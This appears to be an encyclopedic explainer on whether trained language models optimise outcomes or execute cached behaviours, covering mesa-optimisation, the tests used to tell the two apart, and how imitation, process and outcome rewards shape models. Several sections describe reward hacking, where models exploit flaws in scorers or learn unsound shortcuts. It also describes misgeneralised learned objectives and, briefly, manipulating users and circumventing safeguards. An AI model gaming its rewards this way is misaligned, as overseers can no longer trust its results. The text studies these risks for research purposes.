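# Whether trained language models optimise outcomes or execute cached behaviours

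## What is the difference between optimising an outcome and executing a cached behaviour?

A trained language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, could produce an output in two ways. *Outcome optimisation* means predicting what different outputs would lead to and picking the one with the best result, so the choice changes if the predicted results change. A *cached behaviour* is a response or habit of thought that training stored in the model because it once earned a reward or appeared in a demonstration. The situation triggers it without the model comparing consequences afresh.

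Researchers in AI safety study the difference because it affects what a model does in situations its developers did not foresee. A program that selects whatever action achieves a result may find a means nobody intended, including a way around a safeguard. A program that runs stored responses is more likely to do something that made sense only in the situation where it learned the response. For many purposes, developers would prefer a *tool-like* system, which performs the requested operation and has no tendency to achieve the result by other means.

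### Language models and their training

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence *s*, the network assigns a probability to every token *a* that might come next, written *m*(*a* | *s*) in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities are its weights. One run of the network, from the input to the next-token probabilities, is a forward pass. Software around the network then draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on all the text so far, so a long answer takes thousands of forward passes. The weights stay the same throughout. A reply therefore depends on the weights, the input text and the random draws, as *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*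 (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) explains.

A model could compare consequences inside a single forward pass, without writing anything down, or in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer.

Training usually starts with pre-training. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts the model's weights in small steps so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller set of chosen demonstrations, such as questions with good answers. Both are *imitation training*, because the model learns to reproduce existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. The person or program may score each step or only the final result. Developers also apply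 reinforcement learning to long sequences of actions in software environments, where the reward depends on the outcome of the whole sequence.

### Being optimised and being an optimiser

All these stages are optimisation, but the training algorithm does the optimising. It does not follow that the finished model optimises anything.

The standard illustration comes from evolution. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, uses the taste bud as its main example. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. The same taste buds now lead people to eat ice cream in places where surplus calories do harm. Someone who was trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless starving. Taste buds exist because they helped our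 ancestors reproduce, but they contain no aim of having descendants. Similarly, a toaster's designer had a purpose in mind, but the toaster will not reshape itself to fit a whole loaf.

In Yudkowsky's account, taste buds make a person want certain foods, and the person may then make elaborate plans to get chocolate. So a stored adaptation can supply the aim of a person's planning, and that aim can differ from what the selection process favoured.

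*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the vocabulary that most later work uses for this distinction. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without running a search; the optimiser was the designer who looked for a shape that would hold water. In machine learning, the training algorithm is the *base optimiser* and its criterion is the *base objective*. If the network it produces also runs an optimisation process, that network is a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion is the *mesa-objective*.

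The objective a trained agent pursues can differ from the one its developers rewarded. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for red things then earns the same reward as one that searches for doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent searching for red things would navigate just as competently, but to the wrong place.

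An observer can also infer an objective from a system's behaviour alone, which Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective. Even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so they argue that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. They concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimiser.

### A route-finder and a closed road

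Suppose a town has a starting point S, a station T and two junctions, A and B. The road from S to A takes 2 minutes, and a bridge from A to T takes 3. The road from S to B takes 3 minutes, and the road from B to T takes 5. All roads run both ways. The fastest route crosses the bridge and takes 5 minutes, while the route through B takes 8.

A *first-move table* stores the first road to take from each junction to each destination. The program reads an entry, moves to the next junction and reads again. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) describes a working version called Compressed Path Databases, which saves space by grouping destinations that share a first move. Without compression, a table for the 4,580 Manhattan intersections on Vafa and colleagues' map would need about 21 million entries.

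A *stored-distance program* stores the shortest travel time from each junction to T on the original map, which is 5 for S, 3 for A and 5 for B. At each junction, it adds the time along each open road to the time stored for the junction at the other end, then takes the road with the smallest sum. At S, it compares 2 + 3 = 5 for the road to A with 3 + 5 = 8 for the road to B, and takes the road to A.

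A *search program* stores only the map. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, keeps a list of junctions ordered by the best travel time found so far. It repeatedly removes the junction with the shortest time and checks whether the roads out of it give a quicker route to any other junction. It stops when it removes the destination, T.

Suppose the bridge closes. The table still sends the car over it. The stored-distance program also sends the car to A, because the 3 stored there dates from when the bridge was open. The only open road from A leads back to S, where the sums have not changed, so the car shuttles between S and A forever. The search program takes the car through B in 8 minutes if the bridge has been deleted from its map. Otherwise, it recommends the bridge, just as the table does.

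Search can also use stored numbers. An algorithm called A* adds the travel time from S to a stored estimate of the time remaining, and examines the junctions with the lowest totals first. The estimates can come from stored distances to landmarks. If a junction is 10 minutes from a landmark and T is 4 minutes from it, the junction must be at least 6 minutes from T. Suppose A* uses the old stored distances in the small town. With the bridge closed, it examines A first (2 + 3), finds no route onward, then examines B (3 + 5) and returns the correct 8-minute route. The old distances make it examine one unnecessary junction, but they don't change the answer. A* finds the fastest route as long as its estimates never exceed the true remaining times, and the old distances meet this condition because a closure can't shorten a journey.

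This guarantee fails if engineers build a second road from B to T that takes 1 minute. The best journey then takes 4 minutes, but A* still ranks B at 8, reaches T over the bridge at 5 and stops.

| Change to the map | First-move table | Stored distances | Search guided by stored distances | Search on the map alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Bridge A–T closed | Stuck at the bridge | Shuttles between S and A | 8 min | 8 min |
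| Road S–A closed | Stuck at S | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min |
| New 1-minute road B–T | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min | 4 min |

*Amortised computation* is work done once and stored so that the program need not repeat it each time it runs. The first-move table is amortised search because its builder searched from every junction in advance and kept the answers. Training can do the same for a neural network, so Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the computation the base optimiser uses to tune heuristics from the computation the trained network uses to choose each action.

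The route-finders differ in how much they compute before the map changes and how much they compute afterwards, which determines the changes they can adapt to. This difference is a matter of degree. The stored-distance program also compares options, and when the road from S to A is shut, it picks the right detour by looking one junction ahead. Whether that makes it an optimiser depends on how short a search one is willing to count. Storage can also be useful. According to Bast and colleagues, some route-planning methods answer in a fraction of a microsecond while others cope well with live traffic, and no single method is best on all four of speed, storage, preparation time and robustness to changes.

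Chess engines also combine optimisation with cached results. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes how the strongest engines of the time combined search with neural networks that estimate the value of a position. Leela Chess Zero used these estimates to guide a tree search. Stockfish 16 learned its evaluations from those of an earlier version, so its search reused the earlier version's work.

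A single system can also plan in some activities and act from habit in others. People learning to drive plan each manoeuvre, but with practice they change gear and dim the lights automatically, as Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) observe in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. Similarly, an AI system might choose chess moves by look-ahead but repeat jokes it has picked up, an example from Gillen and MacDermott's dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*. Whether a model searches or recites may therefore differ between arithmetic and conversation.

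### Three questions that are easy to run together

Disputes over whether a model "has goals" often mix up three separate matters:

- **Tracking:** does the behaviour still reach the result when the obstacles change?
- **Internal computation:** does the network predict consequences, in a forward pass or in its chain of thought, and use the predictions to choose?
- **Constancy:** does the same result govern the system's choices across different situations, whatever the current instructions ask for?

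*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of two well-known arguments that AI will seize power, similarly distinguishes tracking an outcome from planning towards it and from having preferences about outcomes that hold in every context. Its example of tracking is a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If an experimenter moves the rat six steps away and it walks six steps, we can predict its behaviour better by assuming it will get to the lever than by listing the movements it learned. The essay treats planning and context-independent preferences as further assumptions that each need separate support.

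Each property can occur without the other two. A program could have tracking alone if it stored sixteen first-move tables, one for every combination of open and closed roads in the small town. It reads the list of closures, uses the matching table and always arrives if a route exists. It predicts no consequences when it runs, and the passenger types in the destination. Manhattan, with 9,846 streets in Vafa and colleagues' map, would need 2^9,846 tables. Nobody could store that many, so success across very many unforeseen combinations is evidence of internal computation, though success on a few is not.

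The search program with an outdated map has only internal computation. It compares routes correctly, but it sends the car to the closed bridge every time, and its destination changes with each query. A shuttle whose only table leads to the station would have only constancy. It heads there from every starting point, whatever the passenger asks, and gets stuck at the bridge. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives a natural example, a cactus whose spines help it survive by deterring herbivores, but which keeps growing them in a greenhouse. The shuttle and the cactus have a "result" only in a weak sense, since it comes mostly from the shuttle's builder or the cactus's evolutionary history.

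Two studies of the same neural route-finders show how easily tracking and internal computation can be confused. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of turns from Manhattan taxi journeys, each starting with an origin and a destination. When the network trained on shortest paths was given new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then replaced some of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. A network trained on random walks was far more robust, with 51% of its routes valid even when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns. They still concluded that none of the networks had recovered a coherent street map, partly because a map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained physically impossible streets.

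Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. From its internal activity they could identify the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that activity to move the taxi's represented position next to its goal, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes. It never chose that turn without the edit. A separate internal signal encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this "goal compass", the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations. The failures under detours came largely from interference between the network's overlapping representations of different intersections, and strengthening the correct position signal raised the success rate from 63% to 72%.

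So poor tracking had hidden a good map, but having a map doesn't mean that the network searches it for routes. Beckmann and colleagues identified mechanisms that favour legal turns and turns towards the goal, but neither compares whole routes. In the small-town example, the compass is closer to a stored estimate than to Dijkstra's algorithm. The network trained on shortest paths also had a working compass, although the same method could reliably locate the taxi at only 13% of intersections.

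Forced detours are also a weaker test than closing a road, because they push the taxi somewhere unexpected without changing the streets. A complete first-move table would pass at any detour rate, since it has an entry for every junction.

### The changed-consequences test

A sharper version of the closed-road test is to change what the system's actions lead to while keeping the situation looking as similar as possible, make information about the change available to the system, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

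Psychologists have long tested for this difference with outcome devaluation. An animal or a person learns an action that earns some outcome, and the experimenter then makes the outcome worthless. A goal-directed action stops, while a habit continues because the cue that triggers it is still there. The brain-imaging study *Motivational control of habits* attributes goal-directed actions to an internal model that relates actions to future states, and habits to the retrieval of cached action values from memory. Schulz and Scheuber describe how to run the experiment on an AI agent. Researchers would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length to earn rewards by responding to cues. They would then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless, and test without feedback so that the agent cannot learn from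 the test itself.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to formally define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns of the change and chooses left meets the definition. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider.

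A thermostat is not an agent on this definition either. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy is frozen. Frozen weights do not rule out agency in a language model, because the prompt can report the change and the model's next output can depend on that report.

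Reporting the change to the model always alters the input. The edit should therefore change the wording as little as possible while changing the consequences substantially, and a useful comparison is an equally visible edit that leaves the consequences unchanged. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the second kind of edit, rearranging grid environments without making them harder and checking whether an agent still performs equally well. It also examines the agent's internal activity for information about the goal, before and after the agent reasons.

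Both a pass and a failure can have several explanations. The test measures tracking, and a model may pass because its training included the altered case, much as a sixteen-table program passes. Schulz and Scheuber add that a simple devaluation task has many possible solutions, so they would base their conclusions on interventions inside the network, such as silencing the pathway from cue to response. A system may fail only because the change did not take effect. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions look like habits when an experimenter devalues an outcome inadequately. A system may also fail because it cannot carry out the better alternative, and such a failure is little evidence of how it chooses.

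## What do imitation, process feedback and outcome rewards each teach a model?

All training adjusts the weights to make some tokens more likely and others less likely. Imitation, process feedback and outcome rewards differ in how these tokens are chosen, and so in how much information about consequences reaches the model.

### The three formulas

In imitation training, developers supply a text and gradient descent reduces the *cross-entropy loss*:

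loss = −Σ log *m*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*)

Here *aₜ* is the token at position *t*, *sₜ* is all the text before it, and Σ sums over all positions. The loss would be zero if the model gave every token in the text a probability of 1. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives this formula for fine-tuning on expert solutions. Pre-training applies it to text in general.

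In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself. The *policy gradient* estimates how to change the weights to raise the average reward. With an outcome reward, each answer contributes this update:

(*R* − *b*) × Σ ∇ log *m*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*)

*R* is the reward for the final result, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *b* is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same question. ∇ is the change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. If an answer's reward is above the baseline, the update raises the probability of every token in the answer, including those in any mistaken step. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard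 deviation of the group's rewards.

Process feedback gives each token its own weight, *Gₜ*, which depends on the scores a judge gave to the steps:

Σ *Gₜ* × ∇ log *m*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*)

Developers have to choose how many later steps' scores to include in *Gₜ*. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, *Gₜ* is the sum of the scores for the current step and all later ones, so an early step earns credit for making high-scoring later steps possible. By contrast, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated each step as a separate episode. They sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and moved on.

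The imitation update has the same form as the other two, with a weight of 1 on every demonstrated token. It contains no term for results, so the model learns about consequences only from what the text describes and the choices the demonstrators made. An outcome reward measures a real result, but it gives a single number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, without showing which tokens mattered. If every attempt at a question fails, *R* equals *b* each time and the update is zero. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge on difficult problems. Step scores can locate a mistake, but they reflect consequences only if the judge considered them.

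What a model learns depends on the source of its training data as well as on the loss function. Developers can sample many solutions, keep those with the right answer and train the model to imitate them. The loss is still cross-entropy, but the selection adds information about outcomes. Uesato and colleagues therefore classify a training method by the whole procedure that produces its data, which the code may not fully describe.

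### A sound derivation and a shortcut

Suppose a model can solve a type of problem in two ways. Method A is a sound derivation that gives the right answer 60% of the time, because the model sometimes makes mistakes. Method B is an unsound shortcut that gives the right answer 90% of the time. The model currently picks B with probability *p* = 0.2. The network computes this probability from two raw scores, called *logits*, one for each method. Raising B's logit makes B more likely.

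With an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer, the average reward is 0.6 × (1 − *p*) + 0.9 × *p*. The push on B's logit is the slope of this average:

*p*(1 − *p*) × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = +0.048

The model currently succeeds 66% of the time. Attempts that use B succeed 24 percentage points more often than this, and attempts that use A succeed 6 points less often, so training shifts the model towards B, the shortcut.

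If graders read the reasoning and score A as 1 and B as 0, the push becomes 0.2 × 0.8 × (0 − 1) = −0.16. If the model instead imitates demonstrators who use B 5% of the time, the push is the demonstrators' rate minus the model's, or 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15.

The signs of these pushes matter more than their sizes, because a developer could multiply any push by changing the units of the reward or the size of the training steps. Imitation and process feedback agree here, but they would disagree later in training. The graders' scores keep pushing B towards zero, whereas imitation stops pushing once the model uses B as often as the demonstrators do. If the model used B only 1% of the time, imitation would push it up by 0.04.

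| Training signal | Push on B's logit | Where continued training leads | Push if B becomes right only 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | +0.048 | B almost always | −0.016 |
| Graders score A as 1, B as 0 | −0.16 | A almost always | −0.16 |
| Imitation of demonstrators | −0.15 | B 5% of the time | −0.15 |

The last column applies the changed-consequences test to the training procedure. When the shortcut stops working, only the outcome reward changes automatically. The other signals would change only if the graders or demonstrators noticed and acted differently. This only shows how the training algorithm responds. A finished model might keep using B out of habit or recognise that B no longer works, and the formulas are compatible with both.

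### Two meanings of "process"

In *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. They wrote the essay for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. A process-based system divides a task into parts that people can understand, and its developers supervise each reasoning step directly. An outcome-based system learns end to end from final results.

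One of their examples is an adviser on business decisions. The outcome-based version learns from business returns, so training favours actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. An intermediate version also imitates human choices, but uses predicted long-term results to choose between actions that look about equally good. Their process-based category therefore includes imitation as well as step-by-step feedback.

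A system can have separate parts without being process-based. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, uses one network to represent the position, another to predict the next state and a third to evaluate positions and choose moves. But training tunes all three together to earn reward, so the "world model" that predicts the next state need not represent anything a person could interpret. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts each layer to improve the performance of the whole network.

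They preferred process supervision partly because it works for tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasts decades ahead, and partly because it leaves no outcome measure to game. They also expected strong pressure to tune every component for overall performance, which would make the components lose their separate meanings. To prevent this, they proposed an evaluator inside the system that rejects such changes. One reader objected that the people maintaining a system would face the same pressure and so have little reason to install the evaluator. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to win because they cost less, since developers can reuse a general-purpose vision network in many products.

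A *process reward model* fits only part of Ought's definition. It is a neural network that reads a partial solution and scores each step. The model that writes the solution is usually a single large network, and nobody has divided its internal computation into understandable parts. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps may not reflect the network's internal reasoning.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning directly on these scores can also teach models to exploit flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a related point about mathematics and programming, where developers had replaced learned judges of final answers with automatic checks that are harder to fool. A learned judge of steps reintroduces that weakness. In the example above, suppose the shortcut is persuasive and the scorer gives it 0.9,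 while the sound derivation gets 0.8. The push on B is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.016, so process feedback favours the unsound method.

### Step scores computed from final results

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers often compute labels instead. The Math-Shepherd method has a model finish a solution several times from each step, then labels the step with the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used eight completions per step, so a step with six correct completions would be labelled 0.75. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) contrasts such fractions with human labels, which are either 0 or 1.

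These labels are outcome signals, although they arrive at every step. In the A/B example, the method would label the derivation 0.6 and the shortcut 0.9. The push on B would be +0.048, the same as under the outcome reward, because nobody has judged whether either method is sound. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* describes the procedure as essentially training a value model, a network that predicts the eventual reward from the current position. The stored travel times in the route-finder example served the same purpose.

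*AutoPSV* (2024) starts with a network trained only to predict whether a whole solution is right. It presents a theorem that, with optimal training, the network's score partway through a solution estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. A network trained on outcomes can therefore score individual steps without step labels.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that ordinary GRPO with a single reward per answer is equivalent to training on a particular set of step rewards. Suppose three sampled answers begin with the same words and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. GRPO credits the shared opening once with each reward. Crediting it three times with the average, 2/3, would change the weights in the same way. So the opening in effect receives a step score equal to the average reward of the answers that begin with it. The proof assumes that every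 token counts equally and that each batch of answers is used for one update.

Process feedback differs from outcome feedback in that the judge looks at the step itself rather than at what followed it. Human labels can mix the two. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution and asked them to find the first major mistake, which could be an incorrect statement or a step that the model would have to undo before it could reach the right answer. Identifying the second kind of mistake requires a judgement about consequences. The distinction is even harder to keep in agentic tasks, such as browsing or using software. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, it is often unclear whether an individual action was correct, so researchers have to estimate its quality from eventual outcomes.

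Step scores based on the model's current success rate can also favour the worse first step. Suppose a solution has two steps, and the model can start with X or Y. After X, the answer is right 60% of the time whatever the model does next. After Y, one continuation always succeeds and the other always fails, and the model currently chooses the good one 10% of the time. X scores 0.6 for each step, a total of 1.2, while Y followed by the good continuation scores 0.1 and then 1, a total of 1.1. A model trained to maximise the total would choose X and be right 60% of the time, although it could always be right by choosing Y and then the good continuation.

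Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this kind of failure can occur and that scoring steps by their *advantage* avoids it. A step's advantage is how much it changes the expected result compared with the model's usual behaviour. The good continuation after Y has an advantage of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while the second step after X has none, so the path through Y now correctly has the higher total.

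### What experiments found

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison on a natural-language task, using grade-school word problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. One version learned from outcomes. Given five worked examples, it repeatedly generated solutions and trained on those with the right final answer. Another imitated human-written solutions. Each answered the test questions by majority vote over 96 attempts.

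The outcome-trained and imitation-trained models gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with correct answers, however, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. In one, the outcome-trained model correctly calculated that a character needs 12 face masks, but only after stating that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The reasoning figures are noisy. For the outcome-trained model, they ranged from 7.9% when both raters had to report an error to 31.7% when one was enough. For the imitation-trained model, they ranged from 4.8% to 18.0%.

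The same researchers then trained reward models and used them for reinforcement learning, starting from the imitator. Training with a reward model based on human step labels reduced final-answer error to 12.9% and reasoning error to 3.8%. Using one based only on final answers reduced them to 12.7% and 3.4%. The outcome-trained reward model had apparently learned to check the reasoning, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer.

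They warn that mathematics may be a special case, because unsound reasoning rarely leads to the right number. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. Outcome and process feedback would judge a shortcut that works 90% of the time, like B, differently, but their word problems contained few such shortcuts.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for step labels on harder problems. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model picked the best of up to 1,860 candidate solutions to each competition-style problem, and its choices were right for 78.2% of a 500-problem sample. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing from 100 candidates, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8%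 for an outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for majority voting. Step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that trained the competing scorers on the same solutions.

Lightman and colleagues attributed the result to easier credit assignment, because step labels show where a solution went wrong and a scorer trained on outcomes has to infer it. They described process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method they considered safer also performed better. But they used the scorer only to choose among finished solutions. They never used its scores to train the model that wrote those solutions, so that model had no opportunity to learn the scorer's weaknesses.

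DeepSeek tried process reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Automated labels could be poor, and human labels did not scale. They wrote that a learned scorer inevitably leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Process reward models were still good at ranking finished answers, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues' result, but in training the benefit did not justify the extra computation. The team said their failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

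DeepSeek's main experiment used outcome rewards almost exclusively. The company took a pre-trained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek did not reward these habits directly. The model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because it had learned to imitate pre-training text that contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Smaller models trained the same way early in the project did not improve meaningfully.

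### Does learning from outcomes require much more data?

Researchers had assumed that outcome rewards are a much less efficient way to learn, because one number has to account for many steps. Jia and colleagues challenged this with a theorem about learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Their method looks for a step-reward function whose sums match the recorded totals, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. Up to a constant factor, the resulting error in predicting a policy's average reward is at most

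*H*^1.5 × √(*C* × log(*K*/*δ*) / *N*)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. *H* is the number of steps, *N* the number of recorded attempts, and *K* the number of candidate reward functions. *C* measures coverage and is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes some action in some state to how often the recorded policy did.

*C* is an advance because it compares single steps instead of whole attempts. Suppose there are 20 steps, the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices, and the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a certain action at each step. The ratio is 2 for a single step but 2^20, or about a million, for the whole sequence. The theorem's bound depends only on the single-step ratio, so outcome data are no worse than step data except for factors that grow as a power of *H*.

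Language models largely lose this benefit. If each token counts as an action, the state is all the text so far, which includes every earlier choice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the single-step ratio then essentially becomes the whole-sequence ratio. Their main theorem also does not cover models that learn from fresh attempts during training, and it assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the true step rewards, so both signals reward the same behaviour. In the A/B example they reward opposite behaviours, and no amount of data would change that.

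### Training practice in 2026

Evidence about current practice is indirect because it comes mainly from published research, not from the leading companies' training records. Sullivan and Koller (2026) report that learned process reward models have seen limited use in reinforcement learning because step labels are expensive to collect and the scores are easy to exploit. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* likewise found that GRPO and its successors for reasoning rely mainly on the final result. Researchers are still looking for step feedback that is harder to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, for example, replaces the learned judge with automatic checks on whether each step's output has the required form.

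Models released for general use usually combine these signals. DeepSeek-R1 was first fine-tuned on thousands of example conversations, then trained with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again, and given more reinforcement learning. The last stage added rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on those rewards risked reward hacking. Another reward applied to the reasoning itself and measured the share of words in the intended language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese.

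Imitation can also pass on behaviour that outcome rewards selected. DeepSeek trained smaller models to copy about 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1. A copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with outcome rewards scored 47.0%. In the A/B example, if the demonstrator were an outcome-trained model that used the shortcut 90% of the time, the imitation push on B would be 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7, and the copy would learn the shortcut without receiving a reward for it.

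## Does selecting a model for good outcomes make it pursue outcomes?

Outcome rewards strengthen whatever led to good results, so it is natural to expect that enough of this training will produce a system that seeks good results. This is the selection argument, and it has four steps:

1. Training keeps whatever computation scored well.
2. On varied tasks, comparing consequences scores better than running stored responses.
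3. Training on varied tasks therefore finds systems that compare consequences.
4. These systems aim at what their developers rewarded.

### Training can only keep what the model tries

Reinforcement learning changes the probability of things the model already does. In the earlier example, the push on the shortcut was +0.048 when the model used it 20% of the time. If the model used it once in 10,000 attempts, the push would be only 0.00003, and only about one in 600 groups of 16 sampled answers would contain it. A model can therefore go through all of training without discovering a better method. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on what reinforcement learning selects for, suggests that many current models never learned exploits that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them during training.

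Gradient descent also moves in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm is complicated, and much of it may have to be in place before it improves the score. If partial versions score worse than simple heuristics, training may never produce a complete one.

Training can also keep a useless habit alongside a useful one, because an outcome reward strengthens everything in a successful answer.

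### When comparing consequences scores better

Finding good actions takes optimisation, which either the training algorithm does in advance or the trained model does when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues measure this optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Optimisation during training has to cover every situation the model might meet, but a model that searches can direct all of its search at the current situation.

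Their toy model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose there are *N* kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, and the training algorithm can do *P* bits of work in total. Building a model that can do *x* bits of its own work in each situation costs *f*(*x*). The training algorithm spreads the rest of its work over all *N* situations, so each one gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

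and the best *x* is the one that makes this largest.

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 kinds of situation, the best *x* is 5, and each situation gets 1,002.5 bits, hardly more than the 1,000 it would get without search. With 100 kinds, the best *x* is 50, and each situation gets 125 bits instead of 100. With 1,000 kinds, it is best to use all of *P* to build the search, and each situation gets 100 bits instead of 10.

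The assumption that situations have nothing in common does much of the work here. One habit, such as checking a calculation twice, can serve in thousands of situations, and a task with many such habits behaves as if *N* were much smaller. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the model makes questionable simplifications. They also list other features of training that should make learned search more or less likely:

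| Feature | Effect on learned search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards simple solutions | Favours it | A general maze-solver is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze |
| A need to predict people | Favours it | People plan, and a network could reuse the machinery that predicts their plans |
| Memory between steps | Favours it | The network has longer to finish a search |
| A larger network | Favours it | Training can choose from more algorithms |
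| A narrow task | Disfavours it | A few simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe |
| A penalty on running time | Disfavours it | Training does more of the work in advance |
| Search that programmers have built in | Disfavours it | The network has less need to learn its own |

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues offered no experiments to test these hypotheses. They expected most networks of the time to be collections of tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it.

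A mathematical result partly supports the idea that varied tasks require prediction. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals, its policy must encode an accurate model of how its environment responds to actions. A researcher could recover this model by giving the agent many different goals and recording its choices. The proof covers environments that the agent can observe fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly hidden environments and to agents that can handle a narrower range of goals.

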